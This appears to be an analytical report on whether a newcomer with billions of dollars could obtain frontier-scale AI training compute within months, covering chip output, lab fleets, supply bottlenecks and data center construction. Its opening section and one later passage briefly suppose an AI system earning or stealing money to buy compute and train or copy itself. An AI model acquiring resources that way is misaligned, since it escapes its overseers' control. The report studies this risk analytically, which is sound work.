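# Whether money can buy frontier-scale AI compute on short notice

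## Frontier training compute and the ways to obtain it

Companies make the most capable AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. Tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips sit together in data centers, which are buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. The industry calls the capacity to do this work compute. Only a few companies have enough of it to train a frontier model, one that rivals the best in existence, and they assembled it over years of chip orders, rental contracts and construction. The question is whether somebody else, starting with billions of dollars and nothing more, could get the same amount within months.

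Whether money can buy frontier-scale compute on short notice matters beyond the industry because some arguments about AI risk rely on this being possible. In these arguments, an actor acquires great wealth, spends it on compute, and is soon training a model stronger than its rivals' or running a great many copies of a model it already has. The actor may be a person, a company, a government, or an AI system that has earned or stolen money.

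### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual yardstick. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster, and Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that most of these designers do not manufacture their own chips. (Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, produced many of the estimates below.) TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one working chip, a step called advanced packaging. The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow, so spending more on one does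 little while another is at capacity.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a vast body of data. A single chip would take too long, so many chips share the work. They have to exchange results repeatedly, which requires a very fast network between them. Chips connected in this way form a cluster. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, has looser requirements. One request uses a small group of chips, and a company can serve its users from data centers on several continents. Ten thousand chips in each of thirty unrelated buildings could therefore serve customers well but be poorly suited to training one large model.

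Frontier training does not strictly have to happen in one location. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run spread over several sites. But the sites would need fast links to one another and a single operator in control of them all. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from late 2025, also describes training across several clusters as less efficient than training in one.

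### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is its total count of arithmetic operations. One operation on a number is a FLOP, and the totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten: 1e27 means a 1 followed by 27 zeros. Four quantities determine the total:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the chip's rated speed in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips deliver in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails during a run of several months.

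Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 1e15, for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it delivers about 4e14. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so one H100 performs about 3e21 operations in that time, and a frontier run of 1e27 operations needs roughly 325,000 chips. From here on, "single-run cluster" means a group of connected chips large enough to finish one frontier run in about three months, with 325,000 H100s as the reference case.

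The reference case depends heavily on its assumptions, including the precision of the numbers used in training. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rating. A developer who can train in 8 bits instead of 16 without harming the model therefore needs half as many chips.

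| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Length of run | H100s needed for 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 90 days | 325,000 |
| 16-bit | 30% | 90 days | 433,000 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 90 days | 162,000 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 90 days | 217,000 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 180 days | 163,000 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 270 days | 108,000 |

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and likely more, which falls inside this range. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the common name for Nvidia's AI chips, after the graphics chips from which they descend.)

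A buyer who is short of chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and calculated that runs longer than roughly nine months, with a range of about six to fourteen, are not worthwhile. Training methods improve about threefold a year and chips also become better value for money, so a developer who starts later can overtake one whose run began too early. Epoch AI also thinks that developers can, with engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way, so a buyer whose chips arrive in batches would not need to wait for all of them before starting.

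Few buyers today would fill a cluster with H100s. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e, by comparing peak speeds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the 8-bit ratings for this. On that scale one GB200, a widely used Blackwell chip, counts as 2.53 H100e, so about 128,000 of them would match the reference cluster. They would also use less power. According to the same documentation, an H100 draws 1,453 watts and a GB200 draws 2,090 watts, including each chip's share of the surrounding servers and network. Before cooling, the reference cluster would need around 470 megawatts with H100s, roughly the average consumption of 370,000 American homes, and around 270 megawatts with GB200s.

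An H100e count describes hardware and doesn't include the precision of the training run. Converting a fleet's H100e count to FLOP using the 8-bit speed gives twice the total that the 16-bit speed gives, and both totals may be right for different runs. Published estimates often omit which speed was used, and a twofold difference between estimates is frequently due only to this choice.

The reference run uses about 700 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour. At that rate, the reference run would cost $1.4 billion. Buying 325,000 H100s at their 2022 release price of $34,000 each would cost $11 billion, not including the building, network or electricity. Both prices are old, and neither is an offer from a seller. But they suggest that a buyer with several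 billion dollars has roughly enough to rent a frontier run, and that owning the machine would cost several times more.

### How large frontier runs are

Most leading developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models, so outsiders estimate it. The better estimates are based on known hardware and training time, or on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. When a developer discloses none of these, Epoch AI has estimated compute from the model's benchmark scores. In its tests on models of known size, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

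Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, show how uncertain estimates of training compute can be. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4e25 FLOP and labels the figure "low-precision". In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, it assumed that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With those assumptions, 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the formula gives 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP, or two to nine times the listed figure.

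Grok 4's training run is the largest with a reasonably firm estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described it as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. As a rough check, the 246 million H100-hours quoted above come to 3.5e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Reaching 5e26 would require either 57% utilisation, which is high, or some use of 8-bit arithmetic.

"Largest known" means largest disclosed, and larger runs have very likely happened since. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the chips were Grace Blackwells and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,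 calling the run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. If these were GB200s, 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100e. Ninety days at 40% utilisation would then give 8e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.6e27 in 8-bit. The chip count comes from OpenAI, but the length, precision and utilisation are assumptions, and the result is speculative to that extent.

| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Basis |
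|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Hardware and duration; low precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Hardware, training time and company statements; high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with sibling models; speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Scaled up from Grok 3's training |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8e26 to 1.6e27 | Disclosed chip count, assumed run; speculative |

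Extending the trend gives another estimate of the present frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Starting from Grok 4, that would put the largest run of mid-2026 at 2e27 to 3e27 FLOP. Such extrapolations can overshoot. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's training compute fell for a generation because the company found it more rewarding to put its effort into post-training, the further training that follows the first long run over general data. In late 2025, Josh You did not expect the first 1e27 FLOP run until 2027. A fair round estimate for a frontier run in 2026 is therefore 1e27 FLOP, which is probably accurate to within a factor of two or three.

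Frontier training compute keeps growing while a buyer waits for delivery. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If those are GB200s too, they amount to a million H100e, three times the reference cluster. If the fivefold annual trend continues, a cluster sized for today's frontier will provide a fifth of the compute the leaders use for one run if it arrives after a year, and a twenty-fifth if it arrives after two.

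### One run and a whole fleet

Leading developers have far more compute than their largest training run uses. Here, "lab fleet" means all the compute a developer uses for experiments, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five developers at the end of December 2025. The last column below shows each median estimate divided by the size of the reference cluster.

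| Developer | Fleet, Dec 2025 (median H100e) | 90% range | Reference clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.9 |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX. The five figures are not equally reliable. OpenAI disclosed its capacity in units of power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had, about three-quarters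 of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. This mismatch makes the estimate less certain, though cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain it. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to decide which of the parent company's chips count as the lab's.

All five figures are also a year old, and fleets can grow a lot in a year. OpenAI's grew roughly seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $6.8 billion for cloud compute in all of 2025. The fleets of December 2026 must be a good deal larger than those in the table.

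Frontier developers use much more compute than a single training run requires, partly because they serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. A newcomer without users could do without the first half. The second half is harder to skip, because the final training run is the smaller part of it. Developers also test training methods on small models, generate artificial training data, and run experiments that produce nothing useful. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and later found the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock market filings disclosed their spending.

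A newcomer resembles the Chinese companies more than it resembles OpenAI. Epoch AI argues that copying the leaders' published methods does not save a follower enough on experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, gives a practical reason to experiment before the large spend: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." A failed run at this scale wastes a billion dollars and three months.

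A buyer with a complete and proven training recipe, whether through theft, hiring or being an AI system with the relevant knowledge, could come closer to needing only the cluster for a single training run. That is a strong assumption, and an argument that relies on it should state it. An actor that already has a finished frontier model and only wants to run copies of it does not need a single large cluster, and its demand for compute scales with the number of copies.

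The share of a developer's fleet that a run takes up also explains why existing developers don't train bigger models. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 GPUs in early 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips for its users and its experiments. By contrast, Astra's 100,000 GPUs equal about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet in December 2025, and a smaller share of its fleet by the time of the run.

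By the end of 2025, a single building complex could hold a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size each month in 16-bit arithmetic. At 2.1e25 FLOP per run, twenty runs total 4.2e26 FLOP, so the site could perform 1e27 FLOP in about two and a half months. Every cluster of this size already has an owner and usually a user.

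### Short notice, newcomers and the four routes

In this report, "short notice" means that the buyer starts using the compute within three months of deciding to buy it. Deadlines of one and two years serve as comparisons, because some obstacles that make three months impossible shrink or disappear over two years. Training only begins when the compute is first used, so if the training run takes 90 days and the first attempt succeeds, a buyer who meets the three-month deadline has a model about six months after deciding to buy.

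A newcomer is a buyer with money but no existing chip orders, cloud contracts or data center sites. This excludes a company like Meta, which could shift chips between its businesses in weeks, and any developer that can enlarge a contract it already holds. Stories of very fast expansion often involve such companies, so they are weaker evidence about newcomers.

Such a buyer has four ways to proceed.

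**Renting.** The main sellers are hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which together own most of the world's AI chips. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Even leading AI developers normally rent. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX, which built data centers for its own models, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting is the only way a newcomer might get chips that are already running on the day it decides to acquire them. But other customers have usually reserved those chips, often under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. The newcomer may then have to offer a scarcity premium, an amount above the large-customer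 rate, to persuade someone to give up capacity. The size of that premium, and whether it ever frees 300,000 connected chips at once, depends heavily on the month in which the buyer asks.

**A company can buy chips and put them in an existing building.** xAI did this for Colossus, the cluster that trained Grok 4. It used a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* mentions, and the cluster grew to more than 200,000 GPUs. Using an old factory saves the time needed to construct a building, and the site may already have a power line. The buyer still faces the supplier's lead time, the interval between ordering the chips and being able to use them. It also has to find hundreds of megawatts for a site where the previous occupant probably used far less.

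**Building a site** gives the buyer a purpose-built data center with room to expand. Besides waiting for chips, the buyer must wait for construction and grid interconnection, which is the approval and physical work a site needs before it can draw large amounts of power from the public network. Some developers avoid the interconnection queue by installing their own generators, but they must first obtain them. Nobody expects to finish a new site of this size in three months, so this route matters mainly at the one-year and two-year comparison points.

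**Buying a company that already has compute.** A neocloud or a struggling AI developer has chips installed, power connected and staff who know how to run the machines. Acquiring one could in principle deliver a cluster large enough for a frontier training run in one transaction. However, the buyer has to pay for the whole business and get the consent of shareholders and sometimes of governments. The buyer also takes on the company's obligations. If the company has promised its chips to customers for the next three years, the new owner receives the rental income but has to negotiate with those customers before it can use the chips for training.

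## Counts of AI chips made, owned and in use

Chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The reference cluster of 325,000 H100s is 1.6% of that total, so the world has enough chips for one more frontier training run. Whether a newcomer can get them depends on who already has them and how quickly factories can make more.

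### How analysts count chips

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate it from revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes chip companies' reported revenue, splits it among chip models using company statements and analysts' reports, and divides each model's share by its average price. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, from July to September 2025 at about $43,000 each, or $23 billion in total. The 90% range is 461,000 to 638,000 chips.

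Most of the ranges are wider than this, with the top about twice the bottom. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable because the company has also disclosed how many Blackwell and H100-generation chips it shipped. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium are the least reliable. Amazon's known data centers prove that many of these chips exist, but the evidence for any beyond that minimum is indirect. Mistakes in the model can also make the estimates wrong. Epoch AI once found that its Nvidia code used prices that were too high for 2024 and 2025, so it counted too few chips.

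Dividing the total among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia said that its five largest customers, the hyperscalers, made up slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. To divide that share among the five, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. One of them, the research firm Omdia, estimated that Microsoft acquired 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. But Meta had said that it planned to buy 340,000 that year. If it did, Omdia's count was a third too low. Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by using only the proportions between companies. It then compares the result with what each company spent on equipment and buildings. After this comparison, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11% to 13%. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign, because until 2026 nearly all of them stayed with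 the company that designed them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so the chips OpenAI rents appear under Microsoft or Oracle. Analysts estimate how many chips a company uses from power capacity, which only a few developers disclose. Suppose a company added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and older A100s. Including its share of the server, an H100 needs 1,500 watts and an A100 needs 1,000. Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s, enough for 40,000 of each.

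The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip mix. A gigawatt of H100s is about 690,000 H100e, while a gigawatt of GB200s is about 1.2 million, so an analyst who misjudges how new a company's chips are can be far off even when the power figure is exact.

The number of chips sold also exceeds the number in use because Nvidia often books a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, weeks or months before the final customer switches the chips on. CoreWeave, a neocloud, put its own installation time at about three months in May 2025 and at "within weeks" by late that year. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the whole delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. Both delays are guesses, and the real one could fall outside that range, particularly if many chips were waiting for buildings and power.

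### One buyer's share of the stock and the flow

Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that the total capacity of all chips sold rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 would have grown to about 31 million by mid-2026.

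Estimated sales of individual chips for July to September 2025 add up to 3.9 million H100e. If sales stayed on trend, they reached about 9.7 million in the same quarter of 2026, so the 2026 column below is an extrapolation. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs partly support this estimate, as they also grew 2.5-fold, from 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to about 2 million a year later. However, TPUs are only a fifth of the total, and Nvidia, which sells most of the rest, had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

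| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running stock, H100e | 12–16 million | 31–41 million |
| Sales in one quarter, H100e | 3.9 million | 9.7 million |
| Reference cluster (325,000), share of stock | 2.0–2.7% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Reference cluster, share of a quarter's sales | 8% | 3% |
| Cluster of 1 million, share of stock | 6–8% | 2.4–3.2% |
| Cluster of 1 million, share of a quarter's sales | 26% | 10% |
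| Fleet of 1.7 million, share of stock | 11–14% | 4–5% |
| Fleet of 1.7 million, share of a quarter's sales | 44% | 18% |

In late 2025 the world's factories made enough chips for a reference cluster about every eight days, and by late 2026 probably every three days. A buyer with a fixed target, such as 1e27 FLOP, therefore needs a smaller share of the market each month it waits. This doesn't help a buyer who wants to match the leaders, because frontier training runs have grown faster than the chip stock, and the share of the world's chips that a leading run uses has been roughly doubling each year. The row for a million H100e, about the size of the cluster OpenAI plans for Astra's successor, is the better guide for that buyer.

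A fleet the size of an AI lab's is a much larger purchase. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents made up over a tenth of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. To match that fleet that winter, a newcomer would have had to buy nearly half of the world's AI chip output for three months, or persuade existing holders to give up about a tenth of the chips in use.

### What the large owners leave

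Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Everybody else had about 5.8 million H100e. Roughly 2 million of those were in China, mostly unavailable to Western buyers, and xAI had another 0.6 million. That leaves about 3 million H100e for neoclouds, governments, universities and all other companies outside China, and a reference cluster would be a tenth of that. The 3 million figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the subtraction mixes figures on owners with figures on location.

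Hyperscalers rent out some of their AI compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers, and Oracle bought its AI chips mainly to rent them out. A newcomer who wants to rent will probably have to rent from a hyperscaler, but will have several to choose from. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each level of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers. Cloud computing scores 1,410 on this index, where a monopoly would score 10,000 and seven sellers of equal size would score about the same as cloud computing.

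Anyone buying new chips competes with the same five companies, though their share of new sales is smaller than their total holdings suggest. They took a little over 55% of Nvidia's data center sales for most of 2025. That left around a million H100e for Nvidia's other customers in the third quarter of that year, and a reference cluster would have taken about 30% of it. If the proportions held, the cluster's share fell to about 12% a year later. Nvidia said that its smaller customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, but a first-time buyer would still have been asking for an extraordinarily large allocation.

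Chips from other designers widen the choice somewhat.

| Designer | Sales, July–Sept 2025 (H100e) | Share of total | Reference cluster as a share of the designer's quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,373,000 | 61% | 14% |
| Google | 796,000 | 20% | 41% |
| Amazon | 388,000 | 10% | 84% |
| AMD | 203,000 | 5% | 160% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | 246% |

Large developers can train on more than one kind of chip. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana housed about 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 for Anthropic at the end of 2025. But H100e compares only rated speed, and Epoch AI notes that chips also differ in memory and software stability, and that the conversion works best for training. A newcomer would also want most of its cluster to be one kind of chip, so only one row of the table would count as its supply. AMD, the main alternative for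 a buyer who wants to own its chips, would have needed almost five months to produce a reference cluster, even if it had turned away every other customer. Google and Amazon made their chips largely for their own data centers, so in 2025 a newcomer could only rent them.

### How a chip gets made

Production starts with the processor. TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Its customers include Apple and other phone makers as well as the AI chip designers. The next step, advanced packaging, adds the memory, and Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to 90% of this work. Server manufacturers then build the finished chips into racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and the data center operator installs them. Buyers cancelled or delayed some orders for Nvidia's GB200 racks because the racks overheated.

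Epoch AI estimates that the processor comes out of fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before.

| Step | Who controls it | When | Time to add capacity | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | About 16 weeks before shipment | Two to four years for a new factory | Not the main limit in 2025; among the tightest steps in 2026 |
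| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 8 weeks before shipment | Several years for a new factory | Very tight in both years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 8 weeks before shipment | Capacity nearly doubled during 2025 | Very tight in 2025, easing in 2026 |
| Server assembly and installation | Server manufacturers and data center operators | Weeks to months after shipment | No firm estimate | Possible shortages of ordinary processors |

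Sixteen weeks is already more than three months, and it doesn't include assembly and installation. Any new chip that a newcomer switches on within three months of deciding to buy must therefore have been in production before that decision, almost certainly for another customer. With a year's notice, production time is no longer an obstacle, but the buyer's place in the queue still is.

The main limit on AI chip production has changed over time. In 2023, it was packaging. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers outside China used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value and over 90% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Epoch AI therefore concluded that memory and packaging were the main limits that year. TSMC increased its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years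 later.

By spring 2026 processors had become a limit as well. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names processor wafers and memory as the tightest constraints. AI chips had taken only an eighth of advanced wafers over the previous year, but the newest ones, such as Nvidia's Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU, all need TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which also make phone processors. Those lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance.

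### Redirecting output and enlarging it

Money can redirect chip output within a year. For a long time AI companies got more wafers and memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, who still pay higher prices as a result. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Production capacity can also move from one AI chip to another. In March 2026, when it was uncertain whether Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, the company moved its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin, which had confirmed orders from American firms. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US rule on H200 exports could permit sales of up to one million chips. In H100 equivalents (H100e), that is three reference clusters, and their destination depended on a licensing decision.

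TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Google reportedly could not meet its 2026 production targets because it had not secured enough capacity. If TSMC's largest customers can't buy extra production this year, a newcomer with a few billion dollars can't either. CNAS adds that long contracts often tie up wafer and memory capacity, so additional capacity is "unavailable at any price".

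A larger offer does little because the scarce steps are a small part of the cost of the finished product. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for upstream inputs in general barely changes the cost of what buyers build with them, and that the real danger is losing the input altogether. A buyer could afford to pay double for packaging, but so could every rival, and the bidding would only change who gets the chips.

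Next year's output depends on factories that companies began building years ago. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI chips took off. They were cautious because customers had placed duplicate orders to secure supply after the pandemic shortages, and manufacturers who believed those orders built too much. The memory business had more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, largely because the others went bankrupt in such cycles. The survivors are now investing heavily, but most of that capacity will arrive in 2027 or later, and customers have already reserved much of it. They have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre production through 2028, and had reserved all the capacity of one planned Arizona factory before construction started.

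Much of this evidence comes from executives who have an interest in talking about shortages. Sellers get better terms when buyers fear missing out, and AI companies would rather blame slow growth on a lack of chips than on a lack of customers. CNAS also uses the shortage to argue for tighter export controls. TSMC's refusal of orders is stronger evidence, because a company doesn't normally turn away its best customers just to make its products seem scarce. The processor shortage will probably end sooner than the memory shortage. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while SK Hynix's chief executive thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

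### Room to outbid others

If chip output is fixed in the short run, a buyer's best hope is to get chips that somebody else would otherwise use, and there seem to be many of them. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and that the labs inside Google and Meta used roughly 15%. The rest went to smaller AI developers, systems that choose which ads and videos to show people, image generation, biology, robotics and many other uses.

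The five fleets more likely than not make up less than half of the running stock. Epoch AI's later median estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the running stock if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two. The longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which start from the chips their parent companies own, so the share would then be below 51%.

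OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once there are no more chips to take over from others, they can't grow faster than chip production. The two companies' spending on compute has also outpaced the hyperscalers' capital spending, which has grown by about 70% a year. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold in November 2026.

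A newcomer would need 1% of the stock rather than 20%, but the headroom analysis cautions in a note that the rest of the cloud market isn't all available to buy. Google and Meta make a lot of money from the systems that rank advertisements and posts, and would give up those chips only for more than they earn there. Other owners hold far fewer chips than a frontier run needs, and chips bought from dozens of them would not form a single cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic gained their share over years, mostly through new capacity that cloud companies built for them. The largest quick transfer that Epoch AI mentions is Anthropic's 2026 deal to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e. That is almost exactly a reference cluster, but it came from a rival lab with chips to spare, not from the many smaller users.

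The headroom also matters less when those other users want more compute themselves. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. They concluded that a crunch was near, "if not already here", as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it.

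Emberson and Sevilla's gap between demand and supply is too wide to last. Usage can't exceed supply, so if demand outgrows supply, prices rise or companies ration access until the two match. The supply estimate may also have been low. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity for AI agents, which work through long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year because newer chips have much better memory and connections. Rents for AI chips were falling by then, which would be unlikely if the shortage were getting worse. The May analysis is best read as a description of that spring, when a newcomer would have been bidding against companies that could sell every token they produced.

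### Shipments in 2027

Most forecasts for 2027 are in dollars or gigawatts, so a chip count has to be worked out from them. Sales in 2025 were 13 to 14 million H100e. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 34 million in 2026 and 85 million in 2027.

Spending forecasts give a lower figure. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 30%. Chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so together these imply about 1.7-fold growth, or 58 million H100e in 2027. The same method underestimates growth in 2025, giving 2.2-fold when the actual figure was 2.7. A range of 60 to 85 million H100e seems fair for 2027, as long as the spending continues and memory makers can keep up. The low end of that range is three times what the industry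 had sold in total by the end of 2025, and a cluster of a million H100e would take less than 2% of it.

Much of that output is already intended for specific companies. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026 that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of compute to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That would be around 24 million H100e at the efficiency of a GB200, and newer chips will provide more compute for the same power. Anthropic's portion includes about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says Broadcom is also increasing its output of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Custom chips like these are never sold on the open market, so a newcomer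 could use them only if the company that ordered them agreed to rent them out.

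## Records of data center construction and power connection

A delivered AI chip can't train anything until it is in a building with cooling, a fast network and a great deal of electricity. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he was short of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings that already have power and cooling. The investor Tunguz quotes him as saying that when buildings are late, "You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". A newcomer can wait several times longer for such a building than for the chips.

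### From a bare site to a working cluster

A developer first chooses a site, mainly for its access to power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies are planning some of the largest American sites in the Midwest and South, where natural gas is plentiful and regulation is lighter. Distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the signal takes to cross the globe.

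The developer then needs permits for construction, water use and air pollution, and local opposition can stop a project at this stage. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Near Detroit, a utility suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months.

Transformers lower the high voltage of grid power, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) directs the current and cuts it off after a fault. A site with its own power plant still needs most of this equipment. Inside the building, contractors install the cooling, then the racks of chips and the network that joins them. Engineers test the cluster and the grid operator tests the connection, and unexpected problems in either test add delay.

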